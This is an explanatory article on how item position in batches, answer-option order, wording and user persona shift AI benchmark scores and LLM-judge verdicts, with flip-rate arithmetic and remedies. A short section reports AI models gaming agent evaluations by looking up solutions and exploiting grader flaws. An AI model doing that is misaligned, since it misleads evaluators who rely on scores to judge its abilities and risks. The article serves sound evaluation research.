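# How Position, Order, Framing and User Persona Change AI Evaluation Scores, and When This Points to Gaming

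## What a score is meant to measure, and four things that can shift it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use the scores to compare models and assess their risks. A typical score is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, such as 83%. Readers take the score as a measure of the model's ability, but it also depends on how the evaluator ran the test, including details that have no bearing on ability, such as whether a question came early or late in a long prompt, which answer option came first, how the question was worded, and who appeared to be asking.

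Researchers have measured how much scores shift when only these details change. Some see large shifts as a possible sign of benchmark gaming, which means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

### From a question to a score

An evaluation starts from a construct, a term borrowed from the social sciences, which here means the capability that evaluators want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, asks them to define the construct before they run anything. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. After defining the construct, evaluators choose items, each a question or task that receives its own score. A prompt template turns each item into the text that the tested model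 reads by adding an instruction, labels for the options and perhaps a few solved examples. A program then extracts an answer from the model's reply and, if the item has a fixed solution, compares the answer with an answer key. Essays and advice have no answer key, so evaluators often use a judge, a second language model that grades the reply against written criteria.

Even the step of extracting a model's answer can be done in different ways. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a long-established test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of reading a model's answers. Under a common default, the program counts as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely to come next. A hybrid method keeps the same prompt but compares the probabilities of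 the full option texts, adjusted for length. The cloze method presents the question with one option at a time, so the model never sees the alternatives together. All three are meant to measure the same knowledge, yet when Alzahrani and colleagues changed the extraction method or similar details, some of their 11 models moved by up to eight places in the ranking.

Whatever the route, each item ends up with a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the score is the mean over all $N$ items. In the notation of Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, where $A(x_i)$ is the result of model $A$ on item $x_i$:

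$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i)$$

The mean keeps the number of right answers and drops the information about which items they belong to.

Construct validity concerns whether the mean reflects the construct, a concept that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) bring over from psychological testing in *Measuring what Matters*. A "reasoning" benchmark made up only of school algebra would miss most of what people mean by reasoning, however steady its scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score and still cover too little of its construct. Conversely, a benchmark with excellent items can give a score that shifts with how evaluators administer it.

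### Nuisance factors

*Randomized block designs*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "nuisance factors" for influences that may affect a measured result but are not what the experimenter wants to study, such as the operator who prepared a treatment, the time of day or the room temperature. In an AI evaluation, a nuisance factor is any feature of the test setup that should not affect the score. A score is invariant to such a factor if it stays the same when the factor changes but the task does not. Invariance can hold for the average alone or for the verdict on every item, which is a much stricter requirement.

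The four nuisance factors that have drawn most of the attention are queue position, presentation order, framing and user persona. Each can affect both the model being evaluated and the judge, because the judge is also a language model reading a prompt.

An item's position in a queue can shift its score. An evaluator might put 25 history questions into one prompt to save money, and the tested model might get the date of a treaty right when the question is fourth but wrong when it is twentieth. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found related instability in GPT-5.4 when other, randomly chosen questions and answers came before the item. AI judges also grade items in batches. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, graded one pupil's biology answer CORRECT on its own, PARTIAL in two random batches of 25 answers, and CORRECT in a third.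 It gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.85 every time. Previous verdicts may matter as well as position. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted 73.0% of those that followed a rejection, compared with 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Presentation order is the order of the items a model sees together, such as answer options. For example, a model might pick A on a chemistry question when the right answer is under A, then pick A again after the evaluator moves that answer to C. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, five of the 11 models changed rank. A model acting as a judge has the same problem if it prefers whichever of two essays comes first.

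Framing is the wording and format around the task. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name the Australian capital" ask for the same fact, but a model may answer Canberra to one and Sydney to the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tracks such changes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It separately counts answers that a paraphrase turns from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Xie and Alanwar tested judge models by rewording the grading instruction or renaming the items' labels. For each of their five main models, the more disruptive of these trivial edits changed between 4.2% and 8.4% of the verdicts on harmful comments and pupils' answers. Framing also includes test cues, which are phrases or layouts that suggest to the model that it is being evaluated.

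User persona is what the model reads or can infer about the person asking. For example, a model might give the correct product of 17 and 24, which is 408, to a user who says she is an accountant but not to one who says she is twelve. A judge might also give an essay a higher mark when the person asking for the grade claims to have written it.

Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on what the score is meant to measure, and persona shows this most clearly. The product of 17 and 24 is the same whoever asks, but a good answer about the dose of a medicine may well read differently for a nurse and for a child, and an evaluator testing for tailored advice would want that difference. Order can also matter to the question itself. An option such as "all of the above" makes sense only in last place, and Alzahrani and colleagues checked and edited the questions in those three subjects by hand before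 shuffling anything.

### Noise, shifts and flips

When an evaluator changes a nuisance factor and the results come out different, three things may have happened, and people often confuse them.

The difference may be random variation, which appears even between identical runs. Language models usually choose each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely continuation. But *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) shows that accuracy on college mathematics questions still varied over 20 runs at temperature zero, with the random seed, inputs and computing infrastructure held constant. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, one cause of this variation is the way providers process requests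 together.

Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, the variation that comes from which questions happen to be drawn. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. With another 100 questions of the same kind, A's score would typically differ by about 5, so B's lead of 2 means little even if each model always answers the same question the same way. Data noise matters less when both runs use the same items, because an item that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. Tests that vary a nuisance factor normally reuse the same items, so their main worry is prediction noise. Many benchmark papers address neither kind of noise. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

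A shift is systematic when the factor moves the average score in one direction by more than repeated runs would. Zhang and colleagues placed meaningless pseudo-words totaling about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of benchmark questions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose by 8.5 points and that of Mistral Large 3 fell by 3.0. Judges' verdicts shift as well. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the model Gemma-4 marked 49% of a set of social-media comments as harmful when it read them one by one, and 31% when it read them in batches of 25.

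Then there are flips, which can leave the average exactly where it was. Imagine 100 items and two versions of a test that differ only in a nuisance factor:

| | Right in version B | Wrong in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in version A | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong in version A | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% in both versions, but 10 items have gone from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes between the versions, is therefore 20%. The change in accuracy is the difference between these two groups, and the flip rate is their sum. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the error rates in the two versions and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that are wrong in both, the flip rate is $e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$, as Xie and Alanwar show. In the table, that gives 30 + 30 − 40 = 20. Equal scores put only a loose limit on flips, since with 70% accuracy in both versions the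 flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

In practice, many answers can flip while average accuracy barely changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies of the same models and found that accuracy stayed within 2 points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. That study changed the model and kept the test the same, but the same arithmetic applies when the test changes. It is surprising that the flips nearly cancel, because a right answer to a four-option question can become wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. The paper's explanation is that the models were less confident in their wrong answers. In Llama2-70b, the gap in probability between the top option and the runner-up on MMLU averaged 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. Under one form of compression, 5.0% of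 the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Newer models show the pattern under true nuisance factors. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often a model gets each item right with and without the pseudo-words, then averaged the absolute change across all items. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, this average was 4.9 points after subtracting estimated sampling noise, while average accuracy moved by 0.6 points. Accuracy dropped by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of items. The judges in Xie and Alanwar's main experiment were smaller, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and less consistent. Sorting the same items into new random batches changed 11–22% of their decisions on harmful comments and pupils' answers. Their agreement with human graders hardly changed. The probability that a judge ranks a random positive item above a random negative one was between 0.033 lower and 0.010 higher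 than when it graded items one at a time.

Borderline items are part of the explanation. If an item passes in half of all possible batches, its verdict will flip between two random batches half the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for an item that passes in 95% of batches. In Xie and Alanwar's model, an item passes if its hidden score clears a cut-off. If the context accounts for a small share $D$ of the variance in hidden scores, and the cut-off is at the median, about $\sqrt{2D}/\pi$ of the verdicts flip. A context effect of 1% of the variance therefore flips 4.5% of verdicts, and one of 10% flips 14.4%. The judge's ranking of items worsens only in proportion to $D$, so a small context effect can flip a noticeable share of verdicts while changing the ranking little.

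A flip rate depends on how finely the evaluator divides the verdicts. In one of Xie and Alanwar's tasks, new batches changed the judges' star ratings for 16–21% of reviews, but moved only 2.9–3.9% across the line between three and four stars. Flip rates also depend on ability. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the share of answers that change with the order of the options falls closely in line with rising accuracy, so a weak model will tend to look unstable whatever its developer has done. Noise also causes some flips, so the rate means little without a rerun of the unchanged test for comparison.

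### Who games a benchmark

The definition of gaming given at the start covers very different conduct by different parties. A developer can tune a model to the style of a well-known test or train it on the test items. Researchers call it contamination when test items or their answers end up in the training data, on purpose or not. People often suspect developers of these practices, but the suspicion is hard to confirm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that developers are likely to optimise for and once from other benchmarks. The gaps between the two estimates were not much larger than the gaps between estimates from random halves of the benchmarks.

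Someone who submits a model to a leaderboard can raise its score without improving the model, for example by running ten equally reasonable prompt templates and reporting only the best result. This can be hard to distinguish from honest work, because evaluators often adjust prompts to find out what a model can do at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts adjusting prompts, provided that evaluators do so on one set of items and report results on another.

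The model can also game the evaluation. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe models that look up solutions or exploit flaws in the automatic grader, and evaluators have recorded real cases of both. Evaluators don't have to prove a motive. According to NIST's *Background*, part of the same project, violating the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood.

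Nuisance factors matter here because they create opportunities for gaming. If a score rises when the right answers sit in a certain slot, or when the prompt looks like a familiar test, a developer, a submitter or a model could exploit this, but the rise alone doesn't show that any of them did. Alzahrani and colleagues faced this uncertainty with Yi-6b, a small model that ranked third of 11 on MMLU but fell to seventh or eighth when they replaced the option letters with rare symbols or used the cloze method. Other models of its size hardly moved. Overfitting to the benchmark's style would explain the drop, but they could not check because the training data were not public. A model that had never seen any of the test items might have fallen just as far if it had chosen many of its answers by a narrow margin.

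## Position in a queue of items

Evaluators often put many items into one prompt so that they pay for the instructions only once. Suppose a judge grades 2,000 short answers with a marking guide twenty times as long as an answer. If each answer goes in a separate prompt, almost everything the judge reads is the marking guide. Pipal and colleagues, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, found that batches of 25 to 100 texts cut token costs by more than 80% in social-science annotation and lost less than two points of accuracy.

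Evaluators who have a judge grade several items in one prompt assume that each grade depends on the item alone. Xie and Alanwar call this property separability. They define an item's context $c$ as its slot, the set of other items in the prompt, and the order of those other items. If $Y_i(c)$ is the grade of item $i$ in context $c$, the judge is separable when $Y_i(c) = Y_i(c')$ for every item and every pair of contexts. A judge fails this definition if even one item's grade differs between two contexts, so the practical question is how often grades change and in which direction. Most of the evidence concerns judges, but a tested model generates its answers in the same way when it answers a list of questions in one prompt.

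### How other items affect a verdict

A language model writes from left to right, and each new piece of text depends on everything before it. When a judge grades the twelfth answer in a batch of 25, it has read all 25 answers and has already written eleven grades. Let $x$ stand for all the texts in the prompt, $y_t$ for the grade of the item in slot $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the grades before it. The probability of the whole list of $k$ grades is then

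$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{k-1} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Other items can therefore affect a grade by two routes, through their texts in $x$ and through the earlier grades in $y_{<t}$.

Xie and Alanwar tested both routes by stopping a judge just before it graded a target item, swapping in material from a different batch, and measuring the new probabilities for the grade. Swapping only the earlier grades changed 7–23% of the decisions on the target, depending on the model and task. Swapping only the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%, and swapping both changed 9–22%. In seven of ten cases, swapping both changed fewer decisions than either swap alone. A mismatch between grades and texts seems to affect the model's decisions by itself, so the single swaps may overstate how much each route matters in normal use.

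The first slot provides simpler evidence because no grades come before it. When Xie and Alanwar kept the first item in place and shuffled the others, the decision on that item changed 4.0% of the time. When they did the same with items in four later slots, the decisions changed 10–12% of the time.

The judge's grades for pupils' answers depended on the batch even though the prompt included the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own".

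### Order, slot and membership

In the main experiment, five small open models judged 2,000 items on each of three tasks. They rated how harmful social-media comments were, graded pupils' science answers against a reference answer, and predicted customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. Each model judged every item alone and then three more times in batches of 25, with the 2,000 items randomly divided into 80 new batches each time.

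Xie and Alanwar then redrew the batches in four ways, each changing different parts of an item's context. Membership here means which other items share the prompt, regardless of their order. The last column shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on harmful comments.

| How the batch was redrawn | What changed for the item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same slot, other items shuffled | Order | 9.3% |
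| Whole batch shuffled | Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Same slot, new neighbours | Order and membership | 13.0% |
| New random partition | Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Shuffling the whole batch and drawing a new partition both change the order and the slot, but only the new partition changes the membership. The difference between their results, 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points, is the effect of membership by itself, or about 14% of the flips. The effect of the slot is 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the order of the neighbours, and a small remainder from slot and membership in combination.

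The subtraction is valid because, when a yes-or-no decision is coded as 1 or 0, half the flip rate equals the variance that the redrawn factors contribute. In a random partition, the order, slot and membership are independent of one another, so the total variance divides exactly into a part for each factor and parts for their combinations. Xie and Alanwar measured the order figure in only five slots, including the unusually stable first one. Reweighting it to represent all 25 slots raises it from 9.3% to about 10%.

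Across the five models and the two harder tasks (harmful comments and pupils' answers), order accounted for 62–80% of the flips and membership for 0–14%. Membership's share looks somewhat larger when measured on the hidden scores behind the decisions. In a follow-up experiment that graded every batch in nine orders, membership accounted for 11–22% of the variation between partitions. The measure the researchers chose before the study gave 22–44%, but it put too much weight on the first slot. They report that correcting this makes their test for a membership effect borderline. Membership's share matters for remedies because an evaluator can average out order and slot by shuffling a batch, but shuffling doesn't change which items are in it.

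Sensitivity to small edits does not fully explain these changes. On the harder tasks, a new partition changed more decisions than either of two trivial edits, renaming the items' labels and rewording the instruction. The difference from the more disruptive edit was 6.5–13.3 percentage points. Running the same prompts one at a time, which reveals numerical noise in the computation, changed only 0.5–2.1% of decisions.

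### Why small effects change many verdicts

Suppose a judge marks a comment as harmful in a share $p$ of all possible contexts, and an evaluator draws two of those contexts at random. The verdict goes from harmful to harmless with probability $p(1-p)$ and from harmless to harmful with probability $(1-p)p$. The total probability of a flip is

$$2p(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.9$, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a comment that gets the same verdict in nine contexts out of ten will still get different verdicts in 18% of pairs of batches.

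The expected flip rate for a whole test is the average of this quantity over all items, so very different judges can have the same rate. A flip rate of 15% could mean that every item has a $p$ of about 0.92, or that 30% of the items are toss-ups and the others always get the same verdict. Repeated batches help to distinguish these cases. Xie and Alanwar compared six batches per item. On the harder tasks, between a quarter and a half of the items, depending on the model and task, received at least one verdict that differed from the rest, so the instability was not limited to a few items.

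Under the previous section's rule, a context effect worth 1% of the variance in hidden scores flips about 4.5% of verdicts when the cut-off is at the median. This figure is surprisingly large because variance is a squared quantity, while a flip depends on how far a score moves. If hidden scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a context effect worth 1% of the variance moves them with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. The same item's scores in two contexts will then differ by about 0.113 on average.

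The verdict flips if the cut-off lies between those two scores. With the cut-off at the median, the height of the bell curve is 0.399, so a strip 0.113 wide holds about 0.113 × 0.399 = 4.5% of the items. The exact share of verdicts that flip at this cut-off is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between an item's scores in the two contexts, here 0.99. This share scales with the square root of the context's variance, so an evaluator who cuts that variance to a quarter only halves the flips.

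Standard checks on a judge can miss all of these effects. Evaluators often compare a judge with human labels using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which barely changed with batching in the previous section. AUROC is the probability that the judge ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

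AUROC can hold steady while decisions change because it uses only the ranking of the items, so it stays the same when a judge becomes uniformly stricter or more lenient. Gemma-4 scored 0.827 on harmful comments alone and 0.835 in batches, even though it flagged far fewer of them in batches. Two laboratories that used this judge on the same comments with different batch sizes could report flagging rates 18 points apart without any gaming. Another reason is that new errors can replace old ones. GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments either way, but 16.1% of its decisions changed when the same comments were judged in batches instead of alone.

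Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions between partitions, compared with 11–22% for the smaller models. The larger models' AUROC on harmful comments rose by 0.011 to 0.057 with batching. When they graded each comment alone, they had rated 36–52% of the comments at the same level, and ties lower AUROC. An evaluator who looked only at agreement with human labels would have concluded that batching improved the judge.

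Increasing model size seems to reduce the effect of trivial edits more than the effect of batching. In an earlier run with Qwen3 models, renaming the labels changed 24.2% of decisions at 1.7 billion parameters and 1.1% at 8 billion, while batching changed 24.0% and 12.8%. Qwen3-32B was no more stable than Qwen3-8B on harmful comments. These models are modest by late-2026 standards, and the experiment did not include the largest commercial ones. Xie and Alanwar did see the batching effect in Jev 1.13, a closed moderation model, on two sets of Chinese comments. Batches of 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions, while rerunning identical batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

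Difficulty matters more clearly than size. A review's star rating is usually obvious, and the judges separated good reviews from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.96. This helps explain why new batches moved so few reviews across the line between three and four stars. On other tasks, a judge's confidence only partly identifies the easy items. For harmful comments and pupils' answers, items judged with low confidence when they were alone in the prompt flipped 14–38% of the time, and items judged with high confidence still flipped 6–21% of the time. Smaller batches also helped only partly. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those on single items, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

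### Which way earlier verdicts push

A flip rate doesn't show which way a judge's decisions shifted. After rejecting five proposals in a row, a judge might become harsher or more lenient towards the sixth, and either change would produce flips.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted research proposals more often after a rejection than after an acceptance, by 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Some of this gap would arise even if one verdict had no effect on the next. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so once a good one had appeared, the rest were slightly weaker on average. If the judge had a fixed verdict for each proposal, this alone would create a gap of 1 in 29, or 3.4 points.

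The study's statistical model separates carryover from the quality of the proposals. For proposal $v$ in position $j$, the simplest version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = \theta_v + \beta Y_{j-1} + \gamma \mathbf{1}_{\{j=1\}} + u$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the quality of the proposal as the judge sees it, and $Y_{j-1}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma$ applies only to the first proposal in a batch, and $u$ is a random shift that makes the judge more lenient or more severe across an entire batch. A negative $\beta$ means that accepting one proposal makes the judge less likely to accept the next.

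The estimate of $\beta$ was negative for all three judges, so the contrast was not just a result of which proposals remained. For Gemini, only the previous verdict had an effect. For GPT-5.4-mini, the verdict three places back also had an effect, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, each of the last three did. As a check, the researchers used the fitted models, without refitting them, to predict how often acceptances and rejections would follow one another in 100 new batches. The observed rates fell inside the 95% prediction intervals in 34 of 36 cases.

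The shift $u$ was also large. Its variance for GPT-5.4-mini was 1.173, so a proposal with an even chance in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. These results come from one set of proposals, and the researchers warn against assuming the same pattern for other tasks. The pattern does resemble one in human decisions, though. Xie and Alanwar cite earlier research which found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires avoid streaks in their decisions.

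*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for accumulated message effects on LLM judgments, reports an effect in the opposite direction. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers that Temkit had supplied. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. Temkit concludes that a history of mostly "no" answers makes a judge more likely to answer "no", and likewise for "yes".

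The paper's numbers don't fit that conclusion. Its bias score for a mostly-"no" history is the share of "no" answers after the history minus the share in a fresh conversation. The average was −0.113, so "no" answers fell by 11.3 percentage points. After a mostly-"yes" history, "yes" answers rose by 5.3 points, and after an even history, "no" answers fell by 10.1 points. By the paper's definitions, every kind of history made the judges more lenient on average, and a history of rejections had the largest effect. Examples in an appendix fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments ten times out of ten in fresh conversations, and approved them ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history. This would mean that *AMEL* found an effect in the same direction as the study of research proposals, but the paper's summary and definitions conflict, so it is safer to leave the direction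 open.

Better evidence supports the broader claim that earlier answers affect later ones. The judge's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, while repeated answers in fresh conversations agreed 96.9% of the time. The average shift was 13.5 points on the items where the judge was most uncertain, and 4.1 points where it had always given the same answer. Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty. In a smaller test, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France. For GPT-4.1 Nano, this reduced the shift on code reviews from 30 points to 5, so most of the shift came from the earlier judgments rather than from the length of the conversation. Temkit's program could not read a yes or no in about 7% of the replies. If those replies had all gone against the finding, the average effect would have almost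 disappeared.

Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items of a task in a single conversation, so their earlier answers stayed in the context. The clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Earlier rejections could have made later ones more likely, but the clearly bad items also began at about that point, and a judge with no memory would have rejected them too. Temkit acknowledges in an appendix that the design cannot separate the two explanations. The trend disappeared when good and bad items alternated, as both explanations would predict. The fixed order produced no significant overall shift compared with verdicts in fresh conversations. Isolating an effect of position requires placing the same items in different positions.

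The mix of items in a batch may also influence the judge. Systematic reviews summarise all the relevant studies on a question, and researchers writing them have to screen hundreds or thousands of abstracts. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested two models on 6,642 abstracts from five software-engineering reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

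Whether batching raised or lowered the share of studies that Llama included depended on how many of a review's studies were relevant. In the four reviews where less than 20% were relevant, batching raised the share by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share by 25.3 points. Perhaps the model tends to include a moderate number of studies per batch, whatever the batch contains. This would be a problem for any evaluation with very few or very many correct answers, but the evidence includes only one balanced review, and GPT-5-mini showed a weaker version of the pattern.

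In one review from the same study, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions changed from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. F2 penalises missed studies more than false alarms, and the reviewers would find more of the studies they needed but also read many more irrelevant ones. Hida and colleagues used only one arrangement of the batches and ran each condition once, so part of the change may be noise. Noise is a real concern with GPT-5-mini, because adding one sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the batched prompts changed up to 9.3% of its decisions.

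An earlier score can influence a judge even when the prompt contains no other items. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, graded from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

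This differs from a queue because the earlier score belonged to the same text, not to a neighbouring item. The researchers also never tried a high earlier score, so the result might reflect harsher scoring of anything that had failed before. In one probe that supports this explanation, GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing 5 out of 5 without any history and about 4.4 with it, with almost no difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. For a summary, however, GPT-4.1 gave a higher score when the earlier score was higher.

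Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. The summary's score still dropped by 0.46 points overall, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The warning did work on a different task, checking whether marketing messages followed the rules. A wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and by an estimated zero points with it. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a warning without testing it on the specific task.

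### Shuffling, voting and separate prompts

The usual remedy is to shuffle the items several times and average the verdicts. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* finds that this picks out the best item if that item is far enough ahead of the others. Random orders give every item the same mix of contexts, and a better item is still more likely to be accepted in that mix.

Comparing two groups of items by their average acceptance rates is riskier, because the relation between quality and acceptance is curved. Suppose one group has two proposals whose log-odds of acceptance are 0 and 4, and the other has two proposals whose log-odds are both 2. The groups have the same average quality on this scale, but the first group's acceptance rate is 74% and the second's is 88%. More batches would only make the evaluator more certain of this spurious difference. The study recommends estimating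 quality with the full statistical model and comparing the groups on the log-odds scale.

Someone who needs a decision on each item could take a majority vote over several orders of the same batch. Xie and Alanwar found that this removes flips slowly. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the flips between two partitions, five orders left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. Each added order means scoring the whole batch again. The other items in the batch stay the same in every order, so their effect never averages out. Voting also discards how close each score was to the cut-off. Even with unlimited orders, the fitted model predicts that 4.5–8.9% of the items would still flip between partitions.

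Drawing new neighbours for every vote keeps the result from depending on one particular set of neighbours, but it doesn't remove a consistent shift caused by batching itself. If a judge labels a comment harmless on its own but harmful in 70% of batches, adding votes makes a majority for "harmful" more likely. The verdict from one batch differed from the verdict on the item alone in 10.9–19.8% of cases, and the majority verdict from fifteen batches still differed in 8.4–17.8%. Averaging over batches therefore can't remove most of the difference between batched and single-item verdicts.

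The single verdict isn't necessarily correct, however. For four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict from fifteen batches agreed with human graders on more than half of the items where it differed from the single verdict. Grading items one at a time keeps the other items from affecting a verdict, which is valuable when each item should be judged on its own merits, as a pupil's answer should. But if the task is to choose the best three of 30 proposals, the evaluator may want the judge to compare them.

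Separate prompts are cheaper than they used to be because providers now discount text they have already processed. Suppose the instructions take $S$ tokens, each item takes $L$, and the provider charges a fraction $c$ of the normal price for stored instructions. A separate prompt then costs $cS + L$ per item, ignoring output and the initial cost of storage. A batch of $k$ items without stored instructions costs $S/k + L$ per item.

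If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and stored text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, grading each item in a separate prompt costs the equivalent of 200 tokens per item with stored instructions and 1,100 without. A batch of 25 costs 140 per item without stored instructions and 104 with them. Separate prompts with stored instructions therefore cost about 43% more than batches of 25 without storage, but less than such batches of fewer than ten. Xie and Alanwar note that the discount requires all the shared instructions to come before the item, and that Anthropic and OpenAI store only instructions above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

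People who run their own models can also keep all the items in one prompt and block the model's access to the others while it processes each one. This works only if they hide the earlier verdicts and stop each item's label and position from varying with its slot.

Where the budget still requires batches, an evaluator can grade a sample of items one at a time and also in batches, using two random ways of dividing the sample. Comparing these verdicts requires no human labels. With a rerun under renamed labels as a reference, the comparison shows whether the task is more like star ratings or harmful comments. Temkit suggests using fresh conversations only for items the judge is unsure about. That would catch many of the flips, but confident verdicts also changed in Xie and Alanwar's data.

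## Order of the options in multiple-choice questions

Even when a prompt contains only one question, the order of the answer options can decide the model's answer. One item in ARC, a set of school science questions, asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports that the small model Phi-3-mini chose A when A was "heat", and still chose A when the options were reordered so that A was "electrical", "solar" or "light". A test that used only the first order would have counted the answer as correct.

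### Slots, labels and worked examples

A model that keeps choosing C may favour the option in third place, whatever its label, or the letter C, wherever it appears. It may also be continuing a pattern from the solved examples in the prompt, if most of their answers are C.

An ordinary test can't distinguish these preferences. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific literature chose D, which was always the last option, on 22 of 50 questions. Moving the option texts around can confirm that something other than content attracts the model, but D stays last, so the evaluator still can't tell whether the model prefers the letter or the slot. The evaluator has to move the labels and the examples' answers as well. The table shows what three extreme models would choose on a question they can't answer, if all the examples have the answer C in the third slot.

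| Change to the prompt | Favours the third slot | Favours the letter C | Copies the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the option texts only | Third option, C | Third option, C | Third option, C |
| Print the test item's labels in the order C, D, A, B | Third option, now A | First option, now C | Either, depending on whether it copies slot or letter |
| Move the examples' answers to A | Third option, C | Third option, C | First option, A |

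Researchers disagree about whether an option's position or its label matters more. According to the summary in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues (2024) point to labels as a main cause. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. The bias changed unpredictably from model to model, and they could not work out how much each preference contributed. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that they increasingly chose early ones as the list grew. The study concludes from a control with reversed numbering that order mattered more than the numbers. Position may well matter more than labels in long lists but not in lists of four.

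### What a preference does to a score

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly regardless of the order of the options, and picks C on the rest. It scores 100% if every right answer is at C, but only 60% if every right answer is at A. An evaluator could ask each question in four rotations, moving every option along by one slot each time. Each right answer is then at C once and elsewhere three times, so the average score is (100 + 60 + 60 + 60)/4 = 70%.

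If a share $s$ of the right answers is at C, the model scores 60 + 40$s$ percent. A benchmark that spreads its right answers evenly has $s = 0.25$, so a single run also gives 70%. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also be expected to score 70%. When the right answers are evenly spread, a preference for one letter therefore gains nothing over random guessing on average, and rotating the options does not remove the lucky guesses. Counting only the questions that the model with the preference for C got right in all four rotations would give a score of 60%.

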